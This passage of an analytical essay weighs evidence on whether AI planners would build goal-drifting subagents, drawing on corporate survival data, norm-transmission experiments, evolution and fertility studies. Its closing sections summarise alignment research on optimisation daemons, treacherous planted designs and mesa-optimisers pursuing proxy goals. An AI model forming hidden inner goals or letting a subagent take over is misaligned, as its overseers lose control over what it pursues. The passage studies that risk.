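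A company's risk of disappearing in a given year hardly depended on how long it had been listed, and was about the same after forty years as after ten. The main exception was the first few years after listing, when the risk was lower, perhaps because companies had just raised money from investors.

These figures are less dramatic when broken down by cause of death. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of deaths, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. Another 15.2% of companies dropped off the stock market, and 28% disappeared for other reasons. A half-life of ten and a half years means about 6.4% of companies disappear each year. If only bankruptcy and liquidation counted, the rate would be roughly half a percent a year, not far from Kaufman's rate for agencies. Some of the "other" deaths were probably failures too, so the true failure rate is likely higher. Still, the definition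 of death can change the rate about as much as the difference between Kaufman's and Lewis's results.

A merged company may keep its factories, staff and customers but lose the power to decide what to do with them. It has ended as an independent organisation, but much of what it could do now serves another company's goals. If another system took over a plan-built agent in this way, people might reasonably call the result either the end of the agent or an extreme case of drift. Daepp and colleagues' figures do not show whether a buyer continued the old business or closed it.

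Very few companies in the database died before 1975, and every company present in 1950 lasted at least 19 more years. This suggests that the historical records omitted companies that had failed early. Daepp and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the years from 1975 onwards, and their estimates of the half-life changed by less than two years.

They also calculated from their results that if about 10% of companies disappeared every year regardless of age, around 4,500 out of 100 million would last 100 years and none would last 200. But the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi operated from 578 until 2006, and other companies have lasted for several centuries. A few organisations must therefore be much less likely to disappear than average, and these are also the ones people are most likely to have heard of.

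Most new businesses are less secure than listed companies, which have already done well enough to attract public investors. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, about a fifth of new private workplaces close within a year, roughly half within five years and about two-thirds within ten. The Office for National Statistics reports that only about four in ten new businesses in Britain survive for five years. But a business has to keep paying for staff and premises, and an AI agent that costs almost nothing to run would not face the same pressure.

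### How soon founders lose the top job

An organisation can also survive while its founder loses control of it. Noam Wasserman, then at Harvard Business School, studied 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. In "The Founder's Dilemma" (2008), he reported that half of the founders were no longer chief executive when their companies were three years old. By the fourth year only 40% still had the job, and fewer than a quarter led their companies to a stock market listing. Four out of five of the founders who stepped down were forced to.

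In earlier work on internet companies, Wasserman found that success could lead to founders being replaced sooner. Founders were more likely to be replaced after they finished developing a product, because the company then needed someone who could sell it. They were also more likely to be replaced after raising money, because investors gained a say in who ran the company. So founders often lost control through steps they had taken to make their plans work.

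Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that an organisation's strategy often changes after its founder leaves. Founder replacement is therefore a plausible cause of drift, but it doesn't measure drift, because a new strategy can still serve the founder's goals. A new chief executive might drop the founder's product because another one serves the same purpose better. If the founder wanted to get rich, a successor who doubled the share price would be doing what the founder intended. Wasserman's sample also came from a sector where outside investment is common, and the owner of a small family business is much less likely to face a board that can dismiss her.

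### Planting a false judgement in a group

The laboratory work starts with an illusion in which a tiny, stationary light in a completely dark room appears to move. In the 1930s the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people how far it moved. According to *Autokinetic Effect*, an encyclopaedia entry on the illusion, people who judged alone each settled on their own range, somewhere between one and ten inches. People who judged together gradually came to agree, and they kept to the group's standard when later tested alone.

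In 1961 Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell used this illusion to test how long a group would keep a baseless tradition. They filled most of a group with secret helpers who claimed that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. People judging without this influence gave an average of about 4 inches. After each round of judgements, a newcomer replaced one member, starting with the helpers. Eventually the group consisted entirely of ordinary participants, who had learned the tradition from the helpers or from one another.

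Jacobs and Campbell varied the size of the group from two to four and the number of helpers from one to three. In every version the judgements fell sharply towards the natural level, even in the strongest one, with three helpers in a group of four, which they had expected might produce a tradition that lasted indefinitely. The number of helpers made little clear difference. The tradition survived for several rounds after the last helper had gone, but it weakened because each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he had learned from, and the next newcomer learned from him.

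MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, argued that the planted tradition had been unusually hard to believe. It was almost four times the natural estimate and allowed only an inch of variation, whereas people's ordinary judgements spread over about seven inches. In their own experiment, published in 1976, the helpers gave a wider range of answers, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. Each group had four members, who each made 30 judgements before one of them left. The participants were boys aged 16 to 19 who did not know one another and believed they were helping with research for military and space programmes.

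| Round after the last helper left | 12-inch groups: average judgement | Judgements still in planted range | 18-inch groups: average judgement | Judgements still in planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 inches | 91% | 15.9 inches | 63% |
| 2 | 10.6 inches | 83% | 13.1 inches | 28% |
| 4 | 9.9 inches | 72% | 8.2 inches | 5% |
| 6 | 8.2 inches | 37% | 7.0 inches | 1% |
| 8 | 7.3 inches | 27% | 6.5 inches | 2% |

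Groups without helpers gave an average estimate of 4.6 inches in their eighth round. By the fourth round after the helpers left, no one who had sat with a helper remained, yet 72% of the judgements in the 12-inch groups were still within the planted range. The 18-inch tradition had nearly disappeared by then, and its groups were already giving lower estimates than the 12-inch groups. A founder who asked for more than people could accept ended up with less influence than one who asked for something closer to what they would have done anyway.

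These figures allow a rough comparison with Oliver Williamson's illustration, in which each layer passes on 90% of a founder's intent. Measured by how far the average stood above the natural 4.6 inches, the 12-inch groups kept about 88% of the planted norm from one round to the next, and the 18-inch groups kept about 78%. Each round replaced only one of the four members, so by the time all four had changed, the 12-inch groups would have kept about 60% and the 18-inch groups about 36%. There were only two groups of each kind, so these numbers show only the general size of the effect.

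The drift in the light experiments also had a predictable direction. Participants could all see the light for themselves, and what they saw pulled the group's estimates towards about 4 inches. By contrast, nobody could have predicted that the owl in Bartlett's copying experiment would end up as a cat. To predict how an agent's goals would drift, it would help to know what its successors would do without the founder's instructions.

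### Traditions that cost nothing to keep

Karl Weick and David Gilfillan ran a similar experiment in 1971 with a task that had a correct answer. Three people each named a number from 0 to 10, without talking to one another, and tried to make the numbers add up to a target. At least 25 procedures would work. The experimenters taught some groups an easy procedure and others a complicated one, and then replaced the members one at a time over 11 generations.

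MacNeil and Sherif report that groups with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups with an easy procedure kept it throughout, although many other procedures would have been just as easy. An arbitrary rule can therefore last if nobody gains by changing it. Beryl Buck's restriction, which held, and Albert Barnes's, which did not, also differed in how much they cost to keep.

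Arbitrary habits can last much longer outside the laboratory. MacNeil and Sherif mention English spelling, which French-trained scribes made more complicated after the Norman Conquest and which is still hard to learn. They contrast this with an old US Army custom in which soldiers addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). The custom had nearly disappeared a year into the Second World War, because the army had taken in many civilians and few of them saw any point in it. English spelling has survived even though it is much harder than addressing a lieutenant correctly. Anyone who changes their spelling alone will look ignorant, and dictionaries and schools teach the existing rules to every newcomer.

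### Calling the group an organisation

Lynne Zucker used the moving light to test whether a tradition lasts longer when people think they are part of an organisation. She told some participants that they were making judgements alongside another person, and others that they belonged to a model organisation whose members came and went. A third group was also told they belonged to the organisation, but its more experienced member had the title "Light Operator". The task was the same for all three groups, so any difference between them had to come from the description.

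Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, reports strong support for her prediction. The more the setting resembled an organisation with formal positions, the more faithfully people passed on the planted judgement, the better they maintained it and the more they resisted attempts to change it. A few words of instruction slowed the decay that Jacobs and Campbell had found.

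In a later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization*, Zucker (1987) argued that people keep such practices because they take them for granted, without needing rewards or punishments. She thought punishment could even weaken a practice by showing people that there are attractive alternatives. A settled routine saves people the effort of looking for a better one, but they may fail to notice when a better one exists. This may have happened to Robert Merton's officials, who kept applying rules that had stopped making sense.

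Zucker's review also lists a rival explanation for some of these results, that people may believe someone else has better information. A newcomer might reasonably assume that a Light Operator knows more about lights. If participants were deferring to apparent expertise, an organisation without it might not keep its habits so well. Under either explanation, Zucker's participants, unlike Michels's officials, had no salaries to protect, so her experiment suggests that an organisation can keep a practice going even when nobody has a career at stake.

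All these experiments differ greatly from an organisation trying to keep to its founder's purpose. The participants were strangers who spent a short time on a task that meant little to them, and nobody had written the tradition down or had the job of enforcing it. MacNeil and Sherif acknowledge that people hold on to political and religious commitments for much longer. The participants were also trying to give accurate answers, so when they drifted away from a judgement that the experimenters had planted to mislead them, they were correcting a mistake. Tests of goal drift in AI agents are more relevant here, since software can keep an exact copy of its instructions.

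### Keeping control when delegation pays

Evidence on the creation claim is much thinner. The closest experiment is about delegation to someone who already exists. In *The Lure of Authority* (2013), the economists Ernst Fehr, Holger Herz and Tom Wilkening paired participants as principal and agent and had each pair choose one of several projects. The payoffs were hidden, and the two players did best from different projects. The game had three steps:

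1. The principal decided whether to keep the right to choose the project or give it to the agent.
2. Each player decided how much effort to pay for. More effort brought a better chance of discovering what the projects were worth.
3. Whoever held the right chose a project, and could take the other player's advice.

Principals often kept control even when they would have earned more by giving it to the agent, because the agent would then have had more reason to look for a good project. Players with control put in more effort than was worthwhile, while many of those without it put in too little.

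Coase had argued that people who enjoyed giving orders would pay for the privilege. The principals in this experiment did so by accepting lower earnings. This suggests that people turn down some delegation that would give better results, though it doesn't refute his theory of why firms exist. A planner that ranked plans only by their results would give no weight to keeping control for its own sake, so human reluctance to delegate may lead us to underestimate how useful agents would be to it.

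### The rate that nobody has counted

The most useful figure for the creation claim would be the share of human goals that people pursue by founding an organisation, but nobody has produced it. Business registers count the firms people set up, but not the occasions when someone with a similar goal bought what they needed, did the work themselves or gave up. Case histories omit those occasions too.

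A count of how often people set up organisations to pursue their goals would need to concentrate on hard goals, because the subagent argument is strongest for those and for planners under pressure to find the best possible plan. The share across all goals must be tiny, since people pursue many goals every day, such as getting lunch, and most people never found an organisation. That average would not help much with a goal like eliminating a disease, which a person may have little chance of achieving without an organisation. The count would have to begin with a list of ambitious goals, drawn up before anyone knew how people had tried to achieve them.

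## Genes, survival machines and what people actually pursue

Researchers can learn what an organisation is for by asking its founder or reading its charter, but they can't do either with natural selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett connected the two precedents in a thought experiment about a person who builds a robot for protection, which is relevant to creation, drift and harm. The evolutionary precedent also depends on the claim that people pursue goals other than spreading their genes, which researchers can test with data on how many children and grandchildren people have.

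### A robot to guard a sleeper

In "Evolution, Error and Intentionality" (1987), Dennett imagines someone who wants to see the 25th century and can do so only by lying comatose in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for more than 400 years. The sleeper's children and grandchildren will die long before then, and later descendants may take no interest, so the sleeper has to build something that will look after the capsule.

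One option is a fixed installation on a site with plenty of water and sunlight. Its main drawback is that it can't move if, for example, someone decides to build a motorway there. The other option is to put the capsule inside a giant robot that can notice danger, move away from it and look for new sources of energy. Dennett points out that plants use the first strategy and animals use the second.

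Coase's employer leaves the details of a job open and decides them as they come up. The sleeper cannot make those later decisions, so the robot must make its own plans as circumstances change. Its ultimate goal is to keep the sleeper safe, and it derives other goals from that one, some of which may take a century to achieve.

The story is weak evidence that good plans contain agents, because Dennett picks the robot to suit his own purposes and does not argue that it gives the sleeper a better chance of surviving. A bunker under a desert might well be safer than a machine that travels around for four centuries. Staying put has worked for plants, which Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 make up about four-fifths of all living matter by weight, while animals make up less than half of one per cent. The sleeper needs a robot only if the dangers are too varied for a fixed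 defence.

### How the robot could fail its maker

Dennett warns that some of the robot's long projects may be unwise, however carefully the sleeper designs it. Another robot might persuade it to put a different mission ahead of its own. The sleeper's robot could then work against the sleeper or even destroy itself.

The sleeper also has to save resources, so Dennett advises giving the robot no finer senses than it will probably need. Real animals work this way. A frog will swallow a lead pellet tossed at it, because small dark moving things near a frog are usually flies. Simple senses like these work well until the surroundings change.

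If hibernation becomes popular, the robot will compete for energy and fresh water with other sleepers' robots and with people who are awake. Dennett treats this as an engineering problem and suggests that the robot should be able to form alliances. But a robot that never wavered from its mission might take water that a town needed, because it would be literally pursuing its only goal, the sleeper's safety.

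Only the robot that adopts another mission has drifted from its ultimate goal. The other robots keep the goal but either pursue it badly or harm someone else while pursuing it well. The sleeper won't learn of any of these failures until 2401, if at all.

### From the robot to survival machines

Dennett designed the story to make an argument about meaning. Some philosophers, including John Searle, held that a machine's internal states mean something only because people use the machine for a purpose, whereas human thoughts have meaning of their own. Dennett's robot plans, learns from its mistakes, negotiates and can describe its own internal states, but on Searle's view those states still get their meaning from the sleeper. Dennett replied that human thoughts would then get their meaning from genes, because humans exist as devices for preserving them.

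In *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004), the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich retells an account of evolution from Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976). Molecules that could copy themselves appeared early in the Earth's history. Some of these "replicators" acquired protective coatings and later built more elaborate containers, or "vehicles". The better a vehicle coped with its surroundings, the more copies the replicators inside it left. Genes are today's replicators, and bodies, including human ones, are what Dawkins called their "survival machines".

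Stanovich argues that people exist so that genes can copy themselves, though people often assume the reverse. A child carries a random half of each parent's genes, and by the fifth generation a descendant shares only one thirty-second of an ancestor's genes. The combination that made a particular person is therefore lost, even though the genes themselves can last for a very long time.

Dennett acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, because someone designed the robot, whereas evolution is "a design process that utterly lacks a conscious, deliberate, foresighted engineer". Genes cannot reason or plan, and they only benefit from the process. Evolution looks clever partly because its failures have disappeared. Dennett still thought it useful to talk about what a feature was selected for. Hearts, for example, spread because they pump blood, not because they make a pleasant sound.

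Two other differences matter here. The robot carries the only copy of the sleeper, but a gene has copies in many bodies, so any one body is expendable. Selection also acts again in every generation, while the sleeper gets only one attempt.

### A purpose that changes while the device stays the same

The same essay contains a simpler example, a coin detector in an American drinks machine. It accepts US quarters and sometimes accepts a worthless metal disc by mistake. Its owner then ships it to Panama, where for years the quarter-balboa had the same size, weight and metal as a US quarter. Nothing inside the detector has changed, but accepting an American quarter now counts as a mistake. Dennett argues that the detector's purpose depends on what its new owner selected it to do.

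Someone comparing the detector with its original specification might say it had drifted. Whether the German socialists had drifted also depends on whether we compare them with their founding programme or with what their members wanted at the time.

There may be no correct answer to what an evolved trait is for. The panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone that came to be useful for gripping, and no document records its purpose. A founder's intent can be hard to establish, but evolution had no intent, so human beings can be said to have betrayed it only figuratively.

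The philosopher Fred Dretske told Dennett that a machine might acquire meanings of its own by learning from experience, but could not have them when first built. Dennett answered that nobody can say exactly when learning ends, and that selection is a kind of trial and error spread over generations. They disagreed about what makes a thought or purpose an agent's own. Both views are compatible with a robot acting on goals that its maker had not chosen.

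### A short leash and a long one

The biologist E. O. Wilson claimed that genes keep culture on a leash. According to Susan Blackmore's review, Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* uses the same image to describe how closely genes control bodies. A bacterium is on a short leash, because its genes may specify exactly what it does in each situation. An animal that lives longer and does more meets situations that fixed rules don't cover, so its genes give it general goals and a flexible intelligence.

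Stanovich compares a short leash to a driver's control of her car, and a long one to NASA's control of the Mars explorer. Signals take so long to reach Mars that NASA's engineers had to give the vehicle general goals and let it work out the details.

This comparison makes genes sound more powerful than they are. Engineers can send new instructions to Mars by radio in less than half an hour, but a living person can't receive new instructions from their genes. If people act in ways that spread their genes less well, the only correction is that other people leave more descendants, which takes generations.

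Stanovich thinks the long leash gives people interests separate from those of their genes. A review of his book in Prospect gives contraception as an example. Sex is pleasurable because the pleasure led to more offspring, and people now use contraception to have the pleasure without the offspring. Stanovich believes slow, analytical thinking lets people override automatic urges, and he calls on them to use it in a "robot's rebellion" against their genes.

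Blackmore accepts most of Stanovich's account but asks why being rational should mean putting the individual's interests first. She argues that if no inner self is in charge of the brain, as Stanovich himself says, a person could just as rationally put the whole ecosystem first, or the survival of human genes. Her objection is about what people should pursue, and it does not dispute that they can pursue something other than the spread of their genes.

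### Adaptation executors

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in 1990 that an organism's structure and drives reflect conditions its ancestors met repeatedly, not present conditions. An *adaptation executor* is an organism that acts on drives that once raised its ancestors' fitness, without aiming at fitness itself.

The relevant measure is *inclusive fitness*, an organism's genetic contribution to later generations through its own offspring and its effect on relatives' offspring. A child shares half of a parent's genes and a nephew or niece shares a quarter, so helping a sister to raise two extra children counts as much as having one child.

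Dennett's essay includes a good example, although he used it for another purpose. A newly hatched cuckoo tries to roll any other eggs out of the nest. This removes future rivals for food, but the chick surely doesn't know that.

Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the idea to people in a 2007 essay, "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers". A taste for sugar and fat once led people to the scarcest and most valuable food. People still have that taste where calories are plentiful, so they eat more ice cream than is good for them. He argued that someone deliberately trying to maximise inclusive fitness would not eat a biscuit unless they were starving.

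An adaptation executor and a fitness maximiser behave much the same in the environment where the executor's drives evolved. If that environment changes, the maximiser would adjust, while the executor carries on as before. The number of children people have is a good test of which one people resemble, because it affects fitness directly. Most people in rich countries have small families, even though they could feed large ones.

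### Whether fewer children could mean more descendants

A small family might still be the best way to spread one's genes. Parents have limited time and money, so each extra child leaves less for the others. If children who receive more go on to have more children themselves, the parents' best choice may be somewhere in the middle, as in these invented figures:

| Children | Average number of children each of them has | Grandchildren |
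|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 6 |

The advantage of a small family has to be large for this to work. If one couple has two children and another has six, the first couple's children must each have three times as many children as the second couple's do for both couples to have the same number of grandchildren.

Such trade-offs can be real where people are poor. In *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008) used church registers from eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Finland and found diminishing returns from extra births in landless families but not in landowning families.

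Among the !Kung, foragers in southern Africa, mothers typically waited 48 months between births. Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) describe an analysis which found that this interval gave parents the most surviving children, though critics have challenged that analysis. The same kind of analysis among the Ache of Paraguay found that women waited longer than was best for their fitness.

Evolutionary anthropologists have offered two explanations for small families in modern societies. One group proposed that people who have few, well-educated children eventually have more descendants than everyone else, because their line prospers. Others, including Hillard Kaplan, argued that people's drives no longer lead them to the number of children that would maximise their fitness.

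### Men in New Mexico

Kaplan and his colleagues tested the first explanation in a 1995 study of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. They looked for an intermediate family size that produced the most grandchildren and did not find one. Men from small families had more education and higher incomes, but they did not have enough extra children to make up for having fewer siblings.

The study followed families for only a short time, so it would have missed a benefit that took longer to appear. It also covered only men, and later researchers criticised how it recruited them.

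### Four generations in Sweden

Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) dealt with several of these problems in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They followed 13,672 people born at a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009. They also had information about these people's parents, who had an average of 3.2 children, while the people born in Uppsala had 1.7.

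Small families did help later generations to prosper. Children from families of seven or more got school marks about a third of a standard deviation lower than those from families of one or two. They were also much less likely to go to university and earned less as adults. The benefit of a small family was greatest when the parents were well off. It was much weaker but still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren, for whom family size explained 0.3% of the variation in education, compared with 2% for the parents' children.

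But prosperity did not lead to more descendants. The parents' grandchildren and great-grandchildren were no more likely to survive to 16, marry or have children if the original family had been small.

To look further ahead, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant would have if the birth and death rates of 2009 continued. They multiplied this number by the fraction of genes the descendant shared with the person born in Uppsala, and added up the results. Suppose a woman has two living grandchildren who will each have one more child, and four great-grandchildren who will each have 1.8. Her score is 2 × ¼ × 1 plus 4 × ⅛ × 1.8, or 1.4.

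The number of children a person had predicted this score well, with a correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is almost automatic, because people with no children have no descendants. But the score also kept rising in a nearly straight line up to the largest families, so the best number of children for long-term fitness was far above the 1.7 that people actually had.

By 2009, the great-grandchildren of well-off parents had fewer children than those of poor parents, mainly because each generation in the well-off families had started having children later, so many of their births were still to come. Goodman and colleagues also point out that starting early does not by itself help a family line in a population that has too few children to replace itself. If the line is shrinking, shorter generations may make it shrink faster.

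### How far the Swedish result can be trusted

People choose how many children to have, and those with better health or more money may find it easier to raise a large family, which could hide a real disadvantage of having many children. Kaplan and Lancaster describe the same problem in other species, where animals that have more offspring often have more that survive, but the relationship reverses when experimenters alter the number of offspring. Researchers can't run that experiment on Swedish couples. But hidden differences between families would have to be enormous to conceal an advantage large enough for a two-child family to catch up with a six-child one.

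It is harder to answer the objection that status might help a family's descendants only in a disaster. James Boone and Karen Kessler proposed in 1999 that families could gain in the long run by having fewer children and higher status, if that status protected their descendants in rare famines or epidemics. Sweden had no mass famine or war on its own soil during the years of the study, so the study was not a fair test of their idea.

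The estimate also left out help given to relatives other than descendants. For example, it didn't count an uncle paying for his nieces' education, although that help would raise his fitness only if it led to extra children. Goodman and colleagues studied only one part of one rich country with a generous welfare state.

Together, the studies make it unlikely that modern parents have small families because this maximises their number of descendants. Most parents would presumably not give that as their reason either.

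### Why the same drives now produce small families

*Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) offers an explanation that fits the idea of adaptation executors. Among foragers, wealth is mostly food. Women who eat well conceive again sooner, so extra resources lead to extra children without anyone planning it. Money in a bank doesn't have this effect on the body.

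People also seem to have evolved to put more effort into teaching their children when the teaching brings greater benefits. In a foraging society, extra teaching eventually adds little, because a child can only become so good at hunting. In a modern economy, more education keeps leading to higher wages, so parents keep putting more into each child's education and have fewer children. They also spend longer on their own education and start families later. Because it becomes harder to conceive with age, some then have fewer children than they wanted, which goes against their own wishes as well as their fitness.

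Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that their data did not test this theory conclusively, partly because they ran some of the analyses before developing the hypotheses.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* sets out several competing explanations for the decline. One is that modern contraception separated sex from reproduction, so a drive for sex no longer produces many children. This can't fully explain the decline, because French families began to shrink around the start of the nineteenth century and most of Europe followed between about 1880 and 1920, long before the contraceptive pill.

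Contraception helps to show that evolved drives still influence behaviour. In a 1993 study of French-Canadian men, Daniel Pérusse found that higher-status men had more sex with more partners but did not have more children. He estimated that they would have had more children without contraception.

### Where status still brings more children

In small-scale societies, people who pursue status usually increase their fitness. Turke and Betzig (1985) studied Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll with 446 inhabitants, where people valued wealth and status and sought them whenever they could. Men with more wealth and status also tended to have more children.

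Among herding peoples, men pay for wives in cattle, horses or camels, so a man with a large herd can marry several women. Kaplan and Lancaster write that his control of resources leads directly to more wives and children.

In 2016, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined 288 results from 33 non-industrial societies and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between men's status and their reproductive success. The link is consistent but weak, as status alone would explain less than 4% of the differences in men's reproductive success.

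The contrast with rich countries is also incomplete. In the Swedish study, sons of well-off parents had more children than sons of poor parents, mostly because fewer of them had none. Researchers have also been biased in which societies they study. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists assumed that people in industrial societies were unlikely to maximise their fitness, which may partly explain why they studied those societies less.

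The link between people's drives and their fitness began to weaken even before industrialisation. Kaplan and Lancaster describe suggestive evidence that some herders marry fewer wives than they could afford, so that each child will inherit more. They suggest that once people had wealth to pass on, they may have begun having fewer children than would maximise their number of descendants. If so, the change began thousands of years before modern schools or contraceptives.

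Behaviour that raises fitness can be very harmful. Kaplan and Lancaster cite a study of 75 traditional societies in which the main cause of war was capturing women in 45% of cases and getting goods to pay for a bride in another 39%. The men who fought these wars did much more to spread their genes than a Swedish couple with one child, and they did far more damage. A departure from what selection favours is therefore not in itself evidence of harm.

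### What eight billion people show

The world's population has grown from about one billion in 1800 to more than eight billion. One could argue from this growth that humans still serve their genes well, since there are more copies of human genes than ever before.

But the population grew mainly because fewer children died, and birth rates fell while it was growing. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would peak in the 2080s and then decline. Stanovich's account of selection also matters here, since a replicator such as a gene succeeds, he explains, only by increasing its share among competing replicators. A species can become more numerous while most of its members have fewer children than would be best for their own genes.

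The growth does count against a stronger version of the precedent, in which humans escaped from evolution and ruined what it had produced. By the crude measure of numbers, the genes have done very well so far, even though the agent carrying them doesn't care about them. People developed vaccines and clean water because they wanted their children to live, which happened to help the genes too. They also had fewer children because they wanted them to do well.

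Human drives therefore promote fitness in some settings but not in others, and an observer who saw only one kind of setting would misjudge what people wanted. !Kung mothers might look like fitness maximisers from how they spaced their births, but parents in Uppsala clearly weren't maximising fitness. This supports the claim that a process can produce agents whose goals differ from the result it selects for. It doesn't show that people's goals drifted, since spreading their genes was never their own goal. Whether the same thing would happen to an agent built by an AI planner is a separate question.

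The gap between what people want and what selection favours may not last. If a wish for more children is partly inherited, it should become more common, because people who have it will leave more descendants. Goodman and colleagues had no genetic data, so they could not tell whether this was already happening in Sweden. Any such change would take many generations, and the economy, medicine and family life could easily change again in that time.

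## Whether human evolution is a guide to what AI planners would build

Writers usually cite human evolution as a precedent for how training produces an AI model, but the subagent argument depends on evolution being a precedent for how a planner produces an agent.

| | Human evolution | Training version | Planner version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the searching | Natural selection | A training algorithm | A planner |
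| What the search favours | Inclusive fitness | A high training score | The stated goal |
| What comes out | Human beings | A trained model | A plan-built agent |

Nearly all the published dispute is about the training version, and some of its arguments would not apply to a planner.

### Optimisation daemons and four ways to avoid them

The idea was originally closer to the planner version. Eliezer Yudkowsky described it in Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, a page in an online reference work on AI alignment. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates that page to about 2016 and traces a similar idea to a message Wei Dai posted in 2003.

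An *optimisation daemon* is an optimiser that forms inside a system when another process optimises that system hard enough. By this definition, humans are daemons of natural selection. Their brains at first pursued goals that correlated with reproduction, but after people began to share ideas, their abilities grew quickly and their goals stopped matching reproduction reliably. In Yudkowsky's AI example, an AI optimises one of its internal systems so hard that a daemon emerges there and takes over. The daemon pursues something that had previously correlated with the amount of available memory. Yudkowsky adds that humans turned out more humane than natural selection, but that this is no reason to expect the same of an AI's daemons.

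He wanted at least one of four conditions to hold wherever an AI optimises anything:

1. The optimisation is reliably too weak to produce a daemon.
2. The thing being optimised is too limited to contain one. A small neural network with three layers and no loops would probably qualify.
3. The AI understands the problem well enough to avoid creating anything outside itself that reasons.
4. The AI creates only agents that share all its goals and safety properties. If it avoids large side effects, works on one task and stops when someone presses a button, its agents do the same, and the same button stops them.

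A planner that can put any computer program in its plans fails the second condition. The third condition would rule out all plan-built agents. Yudkowsky warns that a ban on one type of daemon may only lead the search to a similar type that the ban doesn't cover. The fourth condition is the only one that lets a powerful planner build agents, so it matters a lot whether a planner would have any reason to meet it.

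### Whether an ideal planner could be fooled by its own agent

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagined a planner whose goal is to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets directly, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may supply a rocket that reaches Neptune but carries robots that serve the aliens' goals.

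Taylor then reduced the problem to a toy model. A rocket design is a string of bits. A hash function scrambles any string into another, and a design works if its scrambled string starts with 100 zeros. The design is treacherous if its first bit is 1. The planner wants a working rocket most of all, but would also prefer one that isn't treacherous. The aliens know two working designs, one treacherous and one not, and send the treacherous one. The planner can check that the design works, and accepts it because finding another by trial and error would take around 2¹⁰⁰ attempts and a treacherous rocket is better than none.

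Taylor pointed out that the planner is running the simulation, so it should in principle be able to learn whatever the aliens work out. If it could see everything they know, it would find both designs and choose the safe one, and their message would have no influence. An ideal planner could then use its agents' knowledge without being open to manipulation.

A commenter objected that real planners have limited computing power. Suppose an exact solution takes 2ⁿ steps and an opaque program finds an approximate one in n² steps. For a problem of size 50, the exact solution takes about a thousand trillion steps and the approximate one takes 2,500. The planner has good reason to use the program, but extracting the knowledge it contains may take as long as solving the problem exactly.

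Taylor partly retracted her conclusion less than two weeks later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system* (2017). She now pictured an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and levels of subagents with their own subgoals below it. The goal can become corrupted at every level, so an efficient agent would spend some of its resources on defence. If every level needs its own defences, the extra resources compound, so seven levels that each add 10% would nearly double the total.

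She also suggested a limit to the danger. Cancer can kill a whale, but the tumour can't then find food. Any creature that lived as whales do would also need defences against cancer, so cancer gives other creatures no particular advantage over whales. In the same way, a daemon that took over an AI would have to protect itself against daemons of its own. If so, daemons are less of a disadvantage to a planner competing with other planners, but this doesn't help a person whose planner has just lost control.

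One commenter replied that it might be "daemons all the way down", with each agent accepting the risk of being overthrown because it gains as much on average by overthrowing others. Another thought a well-built mind would probably not develop sophisticated daemons, citing the brain's visual system, which never seems to attempt a takeover.

Paul Christiano asked a narrower question in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018). A daemon might make good predictions only because it has realised that good predictors survive. Such a daemon has to decide whether to make good predictions before making them, and a smaller circuit could skip that step. Christiano therefore suspected that selecting only for computational efficiency would not produce daemons. But he had no proof, and noted that if a daemon's workings were cryptographically scrambled, no efficient procedure could turn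 it into a smaller circuit that did the same job.

By his reasoning, a planner that must supply its own computing power has a motive to leave out unnecessary agents. This reasoning works best for tasks such as prediction, where an agent's deliberation adds nothing to the answer. It is less useful when the plan needs something that can respond to unexpected events, as in step 4 of the subagent argument.

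### How daemons became a problem about training

The training version comes mainly from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They wanted to replace the term "daemon", which they thought encouraged people to imagine something human.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well by some internal standard. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. A training algorithm is an optimiser because it searches for settings that improve a network's score. Sometimes the resulting network also searches, perhaps by comparing plans. They call the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and such a network a *mesa-optimiser*, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta".

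The network's objective can differ from the one used in training. In one example, an AI learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same score in those mazes. If the next maze has blue doors and some red objects, an AI that learned the second objective will navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

Evolution plays only a small part in their paper. They use it to explain the idea, and a footnote calls it "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that they don't expect to withstand close scrutiny. They also say they generally treat the base optimiser as a simple algorithm and not as "an intelligent agent choosing to create a subagent", although some of their points apply to that case too. Anyone citing their paper in support of the subagent argument therefore needs to show which points those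 are.

### The case Yudkowsky and Soares make from evolution

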